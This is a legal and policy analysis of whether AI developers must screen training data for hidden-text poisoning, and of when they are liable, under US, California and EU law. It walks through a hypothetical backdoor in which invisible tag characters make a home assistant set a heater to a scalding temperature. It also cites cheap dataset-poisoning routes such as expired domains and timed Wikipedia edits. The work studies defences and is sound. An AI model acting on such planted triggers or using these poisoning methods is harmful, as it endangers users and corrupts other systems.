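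A developer could make the same comparison for hidden text, but the FTC would have a weaker case than it had against Wyndham. Wyndham knew after the first break-in that hackers could get into its network, and the FTC had already published advice on data security. There is no known attack using hidden text in training data, and as far as we know, the FTC has not published advice about it.

The FTC then lost a case against LabMD, a medical testing company, when the Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit vacated the agency's order in June 2018 for being too vague. The order required, among other things, a risk assessment, reasonable safeguards against the risks it identified, oversight of suppliers, and adjustments after testing, according to the National Law Review's *Eleventh Circuit Vacates FTC LabMD Order Does Not Challenge FTC Authority*. The court objected that the order required a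 complete overhaul of LabMD's security but contained "precious little about how this is to be accomplished", as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *In Bellwether Data Security Case, 11th Cir. Rejects FTC Order* (2018). The court held that an order's prohibitions must be clear and precise, according to Hunton's *Eleventh Circuit Vacates FTC Data Security Order*.

The court assumed for the sake of argument that LabMD's negligence was an unfair practice, without deciding whether poor data security is unfair, and rejected the order anyway (Justia, *LabMD, Inc. v. Federal Trade Commission*, 2018). The FTC later began to include specific measures, such as encryption and yearly staff training, in its data-security orders.

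An order to run a "reasonable" screen for hidden text would be vague, as the LabMD order was. An order to remove tag characters except in the three flag emoji that use them would be much clearer, but attackers could get around it by hiding text in variation selectors instead.

Section 5 of the FTC Act does not expressly require developers to screen training data or to disclose whether they have screened it. The FTC could try to establish a duty to screen through an unfairness case, but it would need better evidence of likely harm than is available today.

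### What the FTC is pursuing now

The FTC still acts against false claims about AI. *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission’s Proposed Policy Statement* (Sayyed, 2026) lists recent cases against DoNotPay, IntelliVision, Evolv Technologies and Workado over claims about how well their AI products worked. In August 2026, the FTC finalised orders against Cox Media Group and two other firms over false claims about an AI-powered marketing service called "Active Listening" (FTC, 2026). The three firms agreed to pay a total of $930,000.

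The FTC has become more cautious about other kinds of AI cases. The consumer protection lawyer Anthony DiResta explains in *The Federal Trade Commission's Current Approach to AI Regulation* that the government, in its AI Action Plan of July 2025, told the FTC to review earlier investigations and orders that might unduly burden innovation. The FTC has since set aside its order against Rytr, the maker of an AI writing tool. It would probably still pursue a developer that lied about screening, but it seems unlikely at present to bring a novel unfairness case against one that said nothing about it.

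In July 2026, the FTC published a draft of its *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) for public comment. The FTC (2026) said in its announcement that companies may deceive consumers if they distort an AI system's answers to serve undisclosed ideological objectives. BCLP's *Ctrl Alt Deceive* (2026) notes that the draft emphasises disclosure rather than banning the practice outright. The comment period ended on July 31, and PYMNTS's *The FTC Is Coming for AI’s Honesty Problem* reported afterwards that the FTC had given no date for a final version.

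The draft does not fit poisoned data well. It concerns objectives that a company deliberately gives its model, which a footnote distinguishes from errors caused by the limits of the technology. A backdoor is deliberate, but the attacker chose it, and the developer may not know it exists.

Sayyed also criticises the draft's evidence about what consumers expect. The FTC cites a figure showing that, more than 90% of the time, people accept AI answers without checking them. In Sayyed's view, this may show that people rely on the answers, but it does not show what they believe about how companies train their models. The FTC would face the same problem if it tried to show that consumers expect developers to screen for hidden text.

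### California's training-data summary

Since January 1, 2026, California has required developers to publish information about their training data. The law, AB 2013, covers generative AI systems released since January 1, 2022 that are available to Californians, whether free or paid. Developers must also update the information before they release a new system or substantially modify an existing one. The current text, in AGORA's *California AB-1170, SEC. 35 (Generative AI Training Data Documentation 2025)*, requires a "high-level summary" on the developer's website that covers at least 12 items, including the sources or owners of the datasets, the approximate number of data points, when the developer collected the data, and whether the developer used synthetic data.

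The ninth item in AB 2013 is the most relevant to screening. The developer must state "whether there was any cleaning, processing, or other modification to the datasets", and for what purpose. A developer can comply by answering no, so the law does not require screening.

The law does not clearly require developers to disclose their screening either. Suppose one developer only removes duplicate pages, and another also scans every page for invisible characters. Both could write, "We cleaned and filtered the data to improve its quality and safety." Customers could not tell from that sentence which developer would have caught the museum's invisible "six".

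An earlier draft of the law would have required more detail about data cleaning. The California Assembly's *AB 2013*, a committee analysis of that draft, lists "a description of any cleaning, processing, or modification" among the required items. The legislature later replaced this with a statement of whether there was any cleaning. A description might not have mentioned hidden text, but requiring one would have made it harder for developers to leave out their methods altogether.

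OpenAI and Anthropic have both posted summaries, according to Mondaq's *When Courts Become The Regulator*. Before the law took effect, developers had described their data cleaning in general terms. Anthropic wrote in its 2024 model card for Claude 3 that it used several cleaning and filtering methods, including deduplication and classification. That description would probably satisfy the ninth item if the developer added the purpose of the cleaning, but readers would still not know whether the company looked for invisible characters.

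The other items may be more useful to an outsider. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that a summary may reveal a dataset's source and when the developer collected it, but that the law does not expressly require a searchable list of works. If the source is public, such as Common Crawl, anyone can scan pages from the same period for hidden text. They would learn what the raw data contained, but not what the developer removed.

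AB 2013 has no enforcement provision, but according to Mondaq, California's attorney general can enforce it through the state's Unfair Competition Law. A false summary could also be deceptive under section 5, as the FTC treated the claims in Wyndham's privacy policy as potentially deceptive. A disclosure law can help the FTC by requiring written statements from companies that would otherwise make none.

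xAI has challenged the law in court. In early March 2026, federal judge Jesus Bernal refused to block its enforcement while the case continues. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) reproduces part of the ruling. Bernal concluded that the required summary is probably commercial speech, which governments can regulate more freely than political speech, because it helps people decide whether to use a model or rely on its answers.

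xAI also argued that its datasets are trade secrets and that forcing it to reveal them would take its property without compensation. The judge accepted that datasets could be trade secrets but found that xAI had offered only generalisations about the industry. This was a ruling on a temporary request, so xAI can still try to prove its case with better evidence.

The company appealed to the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit. *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers* (Weld, 2026) reports that California defended the law in July as serving an important interest in transparency. The court heard the case on November 18 and had not published a decision by November 28, according to Popular AI. AB 2013 remains in force.

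The FTC's draft statement also asserts that federal law overrides some state AI laws, but the statement is aimed at laws that make companies change their models' answers. AB 2013 only requires companies to publish information. Sayyed argues in any case that a non-binding policy statement cannot override state law.

### The EU's public summary and private records

Article 53 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models, which include the large language models behind chatbots, to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of their training content. The rule has applied to new models since August 2025. Providers of models that were already on the market then have until August 2027 to comply.

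The European Commission published a template for the summary in July 2025. Providers list the main public datasets they used and describe their other sources, including licensed data, user data and synthetic data. For text they collected from the web themselves, they name the top 10% of domains by the amount of content taken. A small website with 250 poisoned pages could easily be missing from that list.

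The template also has a section on data processing, where providers explain how they respected copyright holders' requests not to use their work and what they did to avoid or remove illegal content. Hidden text is not illegal in itself, so a provider can complete both parts without mentioning it. The public summary does not require providers to screen for hidden text or to disclose whether they did.

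Article 53 also requires more detailed technical records that are not public. These must describe how the provider cleaned and filtered the data, and any other measures it took to detect unsuitable sources. A provider that screens for hidden text should therefore describe the screening in these records, although the article does not require such screening. The EU's AI Office can ask for the records. Companies that build products on the model receive a shorter version that also covers data curation. Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from keeping these records unless their model poses a systemic risk, but they still have to publish the summary.

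### EU rules that mention poisoning

Providers of high-risk AI systems have to follow stricter rules on data and security. These systems include many that employers use to select job applicants or that banks use to assess borrowers. The table compares the rules for high-risk systems with those for general-purpose models that pose a systemic risk. The AI Act presumes that a model poses such a risk if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations.

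| Provision | Duty that could involve screening | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Article 10, for high-risk systems | Manage data preparation, including cleaning, and make the data as free of errors as possible | Cleaning methods go in technical records for the authorities |
| Article 15, for high-risk systems | Where appropriate, take measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning | Security measures go in the same records, and business users receive general information on cybersecurity |
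| Article 55, for models with systemic risk | Assess and reduce systemic risks, and protect the model with adequate cybersecurity | Mainly to the AI Office |

Article 15 comes closest to requiring providers to screen training data. A provider that trains a recruitment system on public web pages would struggle to justify taking no measures against poisoning. However, the article does not mention hidden text or any detection method, so a provider might instead test the finished model or use only sources it trusts.

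Article 10 is less direct. An invisible message might count as an error in the data, but a fluent poisoned document could meet every ordinary standard of data quality. A company that builds a high-risk system on another developer's language model usually cannot inspect the pretraining data, so it depends on what that developer tells it.

Article 55 does not mention data poisoning. The Act's introductory text includes datasets among the things that providers can secure to protect a model, but keeping intruders out of a dataset does not remove poison that was already on a web page when the developer collected it. The duty to reduce systemic risks may be more useful against such poison. In July 2025, the Commission published a voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models that gives filtering and cleaning training data as an example of a safety measure.

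The rules for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. Under the original AI Act, most rules for high-risk systems applied from August 2026. In November 2025, the Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, and August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. On that timetable, Articles 10 and 15 would not apply yet.

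### False claims and silence under EU consumer law

The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive already applies to companies that sell AI to consumers. Article 6 bans false or deceptive information that is likely to change a consumer's decision about a product. The ban specifically covers the results of tests or checks on the product, so a developer that falsely claims to have screened its data could break it. National courts and authorities can require a company to produce evidence for its factual claims.

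Silence about screening falls under Article 7 of the directive, which bans leaving out material information that the average consumer needs to make an informed decision. As in the US, it would be difficult to show that consumers need to know about screening and would choose differently if they knew. The directive does not expressly require developers to screen their data or disclose whether they do, although it could require them to correct a misleading impression.

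The directive protects only consumers, but many of an AI developer's customers are businesses. A separate EU directive bans misleading advertising to businesses, but it has no equivalent general rule on omissions. A hospital or bank that wants to know how a developer screened its training data may have to ask for that information in its contract.

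## When would unscreened data make a developer liable?

In the European Union, a developer whose AI product injures someone will soon be liable if the product was defective, whether or not the developer screened its training data. In the United States, a failure to screen is more likely to decide the case, because most of the available claims depend on what the developer could reasonably have done differently. We know of no court in either place that has ruled on an injury from poisoned training data, so the rest of this section applies general rules to a hypothetical case.

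### The scalded user

Suppose an attacker publishes 1,000 web pages about smart homes. Each page contains a sequence of invisible tag characters followed by a command that sets a water heater to its maximum temperature. A non-profit publisher collects the pages in a free public dataset. A developer trains a language model on the dataset without scanning it for invisible characters, and another company, the assistant maker, builds a home assistant on the model.

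A year later, a user copies a recipe from a website and asks the assistant to read it aloud. The attacker has put the same invisible characters in the recipe. The assistant sends the command to the heater, and the water scalds the user in the shower.

No experiment has shown this whole chain of events working. We assume here that it does.

### Software is a product, but a dataset probably is not

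The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces product liability rules from 1985. It applies to products that reach the market after 8 December 2026. Many summaries give 9 December, the date in the original text before the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) changed it in May. An assistant already on sale stays under the old rules unless a later update substantially modifies it, in which case it counts as a new product from then on.

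The directive treats software as a product, including software used through the cloud, and counts companies that provide AI systems as manufacturers. In our case, the assistant is the product and the language model is a component. The assistant maker is liable for a defective assistant, and the developer is also liable if a defect in the model made the assistant defective.

Information is not a product. In 2021, the EU's Court of Justice applied the old rules to a newspaper column that wrongly told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for hours instead of minutes. It held that the bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. If our assistant had told the user to take a dangerous dose of medicine, the developer could rely on that case. The user would reply that a newspaper only carries its author's advice, whereas the assistant's software generated the advice itself.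 The heater example avoids this dispute because the software took an action.

The dataset is harder to classify, but we think a court would probably treat it as information rather than as a component of the model. The European Union says in the directive's recitals, or introductory notes, that liability should not extend to the content of digital files. A model also does not normally contain its dataset in the way that a car contains its brakes, although a claimant could argue that a "component" can be any intangible item integrated into a product, and that training integrates the data into the model.

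The publisher has a second defence because it gave the dataset away outside any commercial activity. The directive also excludes free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity, but this exclusion does not protect a company that builds such software into a commercial product. If our developer had released its model free of charge and non-commercially, it would escape liability, but the assistant maker would still be liable for the whole injury. Supplying software free of charge is not enough to qualify for the exclusion, since a company can do that as part of its business or in return for personal data.

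Liability also depends on the type of harm. The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property that is not used purely for professional purposes, and the destruction or corruption of non-professional data. It does not cover purely financial loss or a privacy violation on its own. Pallakonda and colleagues built a backdoor that uploaded a user's credentials. That upload alone would not give the victim a claim under the directive, although other laws might.

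### What makes the assistant defective?

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. The test concerns the product, so the user does not have to show that the developer was careless. A model with a backdoor is just as defective if the developer ran an excellent screen that missed the poisoned pages. A notice that training data may contain hidden text does not protect the developer either, because under the recitals, warnings do not make an otherwise defective product safe.

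An assistant that sets a heater to a scalding temperature while reading a recipe would probably fail this test. The developer's best argument is that nobody can expect a language model never to malfunction. That argument might work for an occasional wrong answer about history, but it is much weaker when the product controls equipment that can burn someone.

Courts must also consider cybersecurity requirements that affect safety, and a vulnerability can itself make a product defective. If a product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm, the court presumes it is defective. The AI Act's rule on data poisoning could trigger this presumption for a high-risk system, but a home assistant would not normally be one. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which lists smart home assistants among its "important" products, may fit better. Its main security duties are due to apply from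 December 2027.

### What the user has to prove

The user has to prove the defect, the injury, and the causal link between them. The directive does not require proof of where the defect came from, which makes the case much easier because the user can show that the model has a backdoor without finding any poisoned pages.

An expert could give the assistant the recipe 100 times with the invisible characters and 100 times without them. If it raised the temperature in 90 of the first group and none of the second, the characters triggered the behaviour. The test would not show whether the model had learned the behaviour from the dataset or was following an instruction hidden in the recipe. This may not matter under the directive, because an assistant that follows such an instruction could also be defective.

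The expert needs the version of the assistant that injured the user, which the assistant maker may have since replaced. Once the user has presented enough evidence to make the claim plausible, a court can order the defendant to hand over relevant evidence, as long as the order is necessary and proportionate. That could include the old model, the record of the conversation, the list of datasets and any screening logs. The defendant may also have to compile a new document from its records. Courts can restrict access to trade secrets. If the defendant does not comply with the order, the court presumes that the product is defective.

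A developer that never screened its data has no screening log to disclose. The duty to disclose covers evidence that the defendant has, so not having a log probably would not trigger the presumption. This seems to favour developers that keep poor records, but they would also have little evidence to defend themselves with.

Two other presumptions could help the user:

- The court presumes a defect if an obvious malfunction caused the harm during foreseeable use. The recitals give the example of a glass bottle that explodes. Reading a recipe is a foreseeable use of a home assistant, although the developer would argue that a recipe containing an attacker's trigger is not an ordinary one.
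- The court presumes a defect, a causal link or both if proof would be excessively difficult for technical reasons and the user shows that the presumed fact is likely. The recitals mention cases in which the user would otherwise have to explain the inner workings of an AI system.

The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions, for instance by showing that the user had set the heater to that temperature.

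### Could the developer have discovered the defect?

The developer's main defence is that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. The recitals set the standard at the most advanced knowledge accessible, regardless of what the developer knew. The developer therefore could not defend itself by saying that its engineers had never heard of tag characters or that its competitors did not scan for them either.

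In our case, a simple program could have found the invisible characters before training. They came directly before a dangerous command on 1,000 pages, so a curator who decoded them and looked for repeated sequences would have had good reason to investigate. We therefore think the user has the better argument, though the developer has a serious one. The developer could argue that the defect was the backdoor in the model, which finding strange characters in a few web pages would not have revealed, and that no published experiment had used invisible text to implant a harmful backdoor during pretraining.

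The defence would be much stronger if the attacker had used fluent, visible text that passed every known check. It would be stronger still for the traits that models passed on through lists of numbers, because nobody could have recognised them by reading the data. So even though liability does not depend on fault, a developer that can show it ran the best available screen, and that the screen could not have found the poison, has a stronger defence than one that did not screen its data.

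For a cloud product, the defence may also weaken over time. The directive refers both to the time of release and to the period in which the manufacturer controls the product. A manufacturer that can still update its software keeps control of it. A claimant could argue that a defect nobody could have found in 2027 became discoverable in 2029, while the developer was still running the model. The wording leaves some doubt about which date a court should use.

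### Which countries have adopted the rules?

EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law, and many will be late. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm's summer survey, lists Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania as finished and twelve other countries as having drafts. In November, Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026) listed only Hungary and Croatia as finished. The first survey is probably right about Lithuania, because it gives the act's number and the date parliament adopted it.

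Germany published its law on 27 October. A Swedish parliamentary committee backed a bill that would take effect on 1 January 2027, about three weeks after the deadline, according to the parliament's notice *Civilutskottet säger ja till en ny produktansvarslag* (Sveriges riksdag, 2026). Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reports that Ireland had not published a draft by 4 December, although the responsible department still expected to meet the deadline.

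A directive does not normally bind private companies until a country has adopted it. If our user lives in a country that misses the deadline, the old national rules may apply for a time. They were written for physical goods, so the developer could again dispute whether software is a product. Courts would have to interpret those rules in line with the new directive as far as possible.

National laws also differ in ways that would affect this case. Reed Smith reports that Finland will not allow the defence that a defect was undiscoverable, while Germany keeps it except for genetically engineered products. According to Eversheds Sutherland, Finland and Sweden also plan to drop the word "excessive" from the presumption about difficult proof, which would make the presumption easier for the user to rely on.

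Germany goes further on disclosure. A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026) explains that German courts can order evidence from suppliers and others who are not defendants, and can appoint an expert to examine sensitive material such as training data. But a third party can refuse to reveal its trade secrets, and the court does not then presume that the product is defective. A German user therefore has reason to sue the developer as well as the assistant maker, since only a defendant risks that presumption.

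These powers were controversial. Deutscher Bundestag's *Novelle des Produkthaftungsrechts unterschiedlich bewertet* (2026) describes an April hearing at which the German chamber of industry and commerce called for stronger protection of trade secrets. The federation of consumer organisations wanted a right to evidence before a lawsuit begins. Parliament left out that right but added disclosure by third parties to the draft.

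The directive does not replace negligence claims, which each country still governs under its own law. The European Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability in 2025 (Micallef Grimaud, *The EU's Approach To AI Liability*, 2026). Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026) reports that the United Kingdom's Law Commission, which advises on legal reform, proposed in October to treat software and AI as products. The consultation on this proposal runs until January 2027.

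### Four claims under US law

Product liability in the United States is mainly state law. The American Law Institute, an organisation of judges, lawyers and academics, summarised the main rules in its *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998). Many courts follow it, though states differ, especially on design defects. The table applies the Restatement's three types of defect, and ordinary negligence, to the scalded user's case.

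| Claim | What the user has to show | Does the missing scan matter? |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing defect | The model departed from its intended design | No, even a careful manufacturer is liable |
| Design defect | A reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk, and the model was not reasonably safe without it | Yes, scanning before training would be part of the alternative |
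| Failure to warn | A reasonable warning would have reduced a foreseeable risk | Only if a warning about it would have helped |
| Negligence | The developer did not take reasonable care | Yes, this is the main question |

The user would benefit most if a court treated the flaw as a manufacturing defect. The user would argue that nobody at the company designed the model to scald people, and that the poisoned pages resemble a contaminated ingredient in food. The developer would reply that a manufacturing defect normally affects only some units of a product, such as one cracked bottle, while every copy of this model is identical. It would add that the training ran as planned on the data it chose. Courts have not settled which comparison is better.

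To prove a design defect, the user would propose an alternative design: the same model trained on the same data after a scan for invisible characters. This alternative looks reasonable because the scan costs little and would hardly affect the model's usefulness. The user also has to show that the alternative would have prevented the injury, which should be straightforward if the scan had removed all 1,000 pages. If it had removed only 900, an expert would have to estimate whether the other 100 were enough to implant the backdoor, and the available experiments do not establish a single threshold for every behaviour.

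The case concerns the pages that the attacker actually published, and a scan would have caught those. This weakens any argument by the developer that the attacker would have beaten the scan by hiding the text in another way. The argument is stronger if the attacker used a style rule to hide ordinary letters, because a character scan would then have found nothing. The user would have to propose rendering the pages instead, which takes far more computation for a large dataset.

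A failure-to-warn claim against the developer is probably the user's weakest. A notice that the developer had not scanned its training data is unlikely to have stopped someone from pasting in a recipe. A warning to the assistant maker might have been more useful, because that company could have filtered invisible characters from the input or limited the water temperature.

Negligence depends on whether the precaution was worth taking. In 1947, Judge Learned Hand expressed this as a comparison that courts and lawyers still use:

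B < P × L

B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of harm without it, and L is the size of the loss. If the burden is smaller than the expected loss, a careful company would take the precaution. Suppose a scan costs $50,000 and the backdoor would cause $20 million in injuries. The scan is then worthwhile if it prevents an attack that has more than a 0.25% chance of happening:

50,000 ÷ 20,000,000 = 0.0025

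These amounts are invented, and nobody has measured P. The developer would stress that no hidden text is known to have implanted a backdoor in a released model. The user would point out that researchers have published warnings about data poisoning for years, and that a low probability can be enough when the scan costs so little. The developer could also say that the rest of the industry did not scan, which would be relevant but not decisive. In 1932, a federal appeals court held the owners of two tugboats liable because the tugs lacked working radios, although most tug owners did not supply them.

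A negligence claim has another advantage for the user, which is that it does not require the model to be a product.

### Do US courts treat AI as a product?

The most important ruling so far is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia sued the company behind the chatbot service Character.AI after her 14-year-old son, who had used it heavily, died by suicide. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway of the federal district court in Orlando, Florida, let most of the case proceed. She treated the app as a product for claims about defects in the app itself, but not for claims about the ideas or expressions in it. She also declined to rule at that stage that the chatbot's output was protected speech.

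Our user's claim should fall on the right side of that line, since it concerns a command to a heater. A claim about dangerous medical advice would be closer to the line, because the user would argue that the backdoor is the defect and the developer would argue that the words caused the harm.

Conway also allowed a claim that Google was liable as the maker of a component, based on allegations that it helped develop the underlying model. The ruling is encouraging for a user who wants to sue a model's developer as well as the company that sold the assistant, but it only decided that the claims could continue. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury heard the evidence and no appeals court reviewed the reasoning. Other families have brought similar claims against OpenAI in California. We know of no appeals court decision on whether a language model is a product.

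Earlier cases show why the answer could differ between states. In *Rodgers v. Christie* (2020), a federal appeals court held that a tool for estimating the risk of releasing defendants before trial was not a product under New Jersey law. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), another federal appeals court refused to apply product liability to a book about mushrooms after two readers relied on it and became seriously ill, but suggested that software that fails to do what it was designed to do might be different.

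Both cases would help the dataset's publisher, which supplied only information. A better case for the user is *Brocklesby v. United States* (1985), in which an appeals court upheld liability for a defective aviation chart even though the error came from the government procedure that the chart showed. By analogy, a developer may be liable even if someone else supplied the bad data.

Congress could settle the question by passing the AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025. The bill would classify AI systems as products and let injured people sue developers in federal court over harms from causes such as defective design or inadequate warnings. As far as we know, Congress has not passed it. If the bill does not pass before the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce it.

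If the bill passed, a plaintiff would still have to connect the missing scan with the injury. Under the directive, our user can win by showing that the assistant has a dangerous backdoor. A US claim for negligence or defective design also requires showing that hidden text in the dataset caused the backdoor, because otherwise a scan could not have prevented the injury.

### Connecting the poison to the injury

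The user would have to establish several facts in turn:

1. The poisoned pages were in the version of the dataset that the developer used.
2. They survived cleaning and reached the model in training.
3. The model learned the backdoor from them.
4. The recipe contained the trigger, and the assistant responded to it.
5. A reasonable scan would have removed enough of the pages.

The third step is the hardest. Retraining the model without the poisoned pages would be the cleanest test, but it could cost far more than the claim is worth. An expert could instead train smaller models with and without the pages, or test an earlier model from the same developer that was not trained on the dataset. If the earlier model never responded to the characters, it would also be less likely that the assistant was just following an instruction hidden in the recipe.

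The developer would object, fairly, that a small model proves little about a large one and that two generations of a model differ in many other ways. However, the user does not need certainty, because a civil case usually requires showing only that a claim is more likely true than not. If an unusual sequence of characters appears on 1,000 pages before the same command, and later makes the model produce that command, that would be persuasive evidence even without retraining.

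US courts also let a jury infer a defect from an accident that would not ordinarily happen without one, if the evidence rules out other causes well enough. This could help our user prove that the assistant was defective, but it would not show that the developer should have scanned its data.

### The attacker's part

Under the directive, the developer owes the injured user just as much even though an attacker planted the poison and the trigger on purpose. The recitals give the example of a third party who exploits a weakness in a product's cybersecurity. The developer can pay less only if the user was also at fault, for instance by negligently failing to install an update that would have fixed the problem.

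In the United States, someone else's deliberate crime can relieve a developer of liability. The developer would argue that nobody could have expected such an unusual attack. The user would answer that scans are meant to prevent deliberate poisoning. US courts generally accept the user's reasoning and hold that a company that negligently leaves people exposed to a particular crime cannot avoid liability just because the crime then happens. Whether this rule applies here depends on how foreseeable the attack was, which is the same uncertainty that made P hard to estimate.

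Even if the user wins, the developer may owe only part of the loss, because some states let a jury assign some of the fault to the attacker and make each defendant pay only its own share. If the loss is $1 million and the jury assigns 80% of the fault to the attacker, the developer might owe only $200,000. The user would probably never recover the rest, because nobody knows who the attacker is. Other states do not let a negligent company reduce its share this way.

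### Who pays

Under the directive, the user can claim the full amount from either the assistant maker or the developer. Whichever one pays can then try to recover money from the other under national law. Their contract can divide the cost between them, but neither company can use a contract to limit what it owes the user. If a company is outside the EU, the user can also sue the importer or the company's authorised representative in the EU.

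The developer's best defense is that the assistant maker designed the system badly. A component maker is not liable if the defect comes from the design of the finished product, and the assistant maker let a language model control a water heater without capping the temperature at a safe level. The assistant maker would reply that the developer sold a model with a hidden backdoor, which no customer could have found by reading the model's documentation. A court could find both companies liable, since either a temperature cap or a scan of the training data would have prevented the injury.

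A small software company can also make an agreement with the manufacturer that uses its software, under which the manufacturer will not try to recover compensation from the software company. The injured user can still sue the company.

In the United States, the user would also sue both companies, and their contract would often determine which of them ultimately pays. The user would have little reason to sue the non-profit publisher. It supplied information for free, may have little money, and could argue that the developer was better placed to check the data before building a product from it.

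A time limit can also protect the companies. Under the directive, the right to compensation normally ends ten years after a product reaches the market, unless the injured person has already started a case. The limit extends to 25 years when an injury is slow to appear, but not when a defect stays hidden. If the attacker waited eleven years before publishing the recipe and nobody had substantially modified the assistant in the meantime, the user would have no claim under the directive.

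## How could a duty to screen and disclose be written?

Liability law applies after someone has been hurt, and a court may need years to decide what a careful developer would have done. A legislator, regulator or standards body could set out the duty in advance. It would have to decide who must screen training data, how thoroughly they must screen it, and who learns the results. We know of no official proposal for a duty specific to hidden text, so the designs compared here are our own except where we credit someone else. We think the evidence supports a firm rule for invisible characters, which are easy to find, and more flexible duties for other kinds of poisoning.

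### What official guidance already recommends

The most detailed advice is in *AI Data Security* (2025), which the US National Security Agency wrote with the FBI, the US cybersecurity agency CISA, and agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It advises anyone who takes in a dataset to check it for malicious material as far as possible and to sign it digitally. It says prescribing exact filtering methods is impractical for now and calls filtering "a best-effort endeavor". Ideally, curators and model developers would describe their filters and provide evidence, such as test results, that the filters work.

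The agencies also warn that it is harder to defend against subtle edits, such as hidden watermarks, that look valid to human reviewers but affect how a machine interprets the data.

The UK government's voluntary *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) became the basis for a European standard, ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025). Both say that developers "shall apply checks and sanitisation" to their data and document where public training data came from. A standard like this binds a company only if a law or a contract refers to it.

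Neither text specifies which checks to run. ETSI's guide to the first version of the standard gives examples for different kinds of company. Its example for a company that develops a large language model is a set of scripts that scan text for bias, offensive language and duplicates. A developer could follow that example without checking for invisible characters.

US guidance is similarly general. The standards agency NIST published *Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models*, by Booth, Souppaya and colleagues. According to the summary *NIST SP 800-218A*, one of the tasks is to analyse data for signs of poisoning and tampering before using it.

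### Who should screen?

NIST's taxonomy of attacks, by Vassilev and colleagues, notes that different organisations often collect the data, train the model and build applications on it. Few of them can see everything. ETSI's standard therefore bases each organisation's duty to check data on the access it has. A duty to screen for hidden text could follow the same principle.

| Party | What it can usually check | Possible duty |
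|---|---|---|
| Dataset publisher | The extracted text, and the original pages if it kept them | Scan the text and publish the results with a hash of each release |
| Model developer | All the text it trains on, but not always the original pages | Make sure that someone has scanned all of it, and fill the gaps |
| Company that fine-tunes | Its own data, but rarely the pretraining data | Screen its own data and pass on the developer's disclosure |
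| Seller | Documents from its suppliers | Pass on the disclosure without exaggerating it |

We would put the main duty on the model developer, which chooses the data and is the last to handle it before training. A duty on the publisher alone would fail when the dataset is a list of web addresses, because the pages may change after the publisher checks them. The NSA reports that an attacker can often buy enough expired domains to poison such a dataset for about $1,000, and for as little as $60 for COYO-700M, a collection of captioned images. The agency advises developers to discard any download that does not match the publisher's hash.

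Some attacks are easier for the publisher to prevent. Wikipedia releases copies of its pages at known times, so an attacker can edit a page just before it is copied and get the edit into the dataset before anyone reverts it. According to the NSA, this could poison up to 6.5% of Wikipedia. The agency suggests that publishers copy pages in random order, or hold back edits until someone has reviewed them.

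The UK government says that companies that only sell models, without developing or deploying them, are probably outside its code. A disclosure duty should still cover them, because they may be the only companies a customer deals with. Whatever the training data contains, the company that builds the final product should also follow NIST's recommendation to treat the model as an untrusted component and limit the damage its output can do, for example by capping the temperature of a water heater.

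A duty to screen could be hard on small and open projects. The NSA advises organisations that cannot afford proper checks to avoid web-crawled datasets until there is a trusted system for sharing them. This is reasonable advice for a bank, but as law it would cut small developers off from the main source of pretraining text. A better rule would let them rely on a publisher's signed scan if the hash matches their copy. ETSI's guide suggests other inexpensive measures for open projects, such as a form on which contributors must give the web address and collection time of any data they add.

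ETSI's standard is not meant for academics whose systems are only for research and will never be deployed. A law could include the same exemption. However, research datasets are often used to train commercial models, so the exemption should not cover companies that deploy models trained on them.

### A fixed rule for invisible characters

A fixed rule tells developers exactly what to do. For invisible characters, it could read:

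> Before training, the developer must check every code point in the extracted text. It must remove each invisible character that has no visible effect in its position, or record why it kept the character.

Developers would be able to tell in advance whether they had complied, which the court found LabMD could not do under the FTC's order. Complying should also cost little.

The words "in its position" protect languages that need invisible characters. A ban on all zero-width characters would be simpler to enforce, but it would damage text in languages such as Persian and Sinhala. Even with those words, the rule depends on how well each developer writes its exceptions, so the law could also require developers to report how much text they altered or dropped in each language and to investigate any language with unusually high losses.

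Rights holders have a different objection, because the rule would make developers delete ownership marks like those of Li, Eichler and colleagues. A developer that had copied documents without permission could use the duty to screen as an excuse for destroying evidence of the copying. A scanner cannot tell an ownership mark from an attacker's trigger, and a public register of marks would not help, because an attacker could register a trigger too.

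One compromise is to require developers to keep the deleted sequences, with the address of each document, and to answer owners who ask whether their mark was in the data. NSA's advice that "suspicious data should not be stored" would rule this out if a law adopted it literally, so the law should allow a separate copy that nobody trains on. Owners would still have to trust the developer's records, whereas they could have tested the model for the mark themselves if it had not been deleted. US lawmakers would also have to consider the existing ban on removing copyright information to conceal infringement.

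Rules that list specific characters or techniques become outdated. Unicode adds characters in most years, and a rule that names only zero-width characters would miss variation selectors. US federal regulations can incorporate only a particular edition of an outside standard, so they could not stay current by referring to the latest Unicode tables. The rule above avoids these problems by describing what the characters do.

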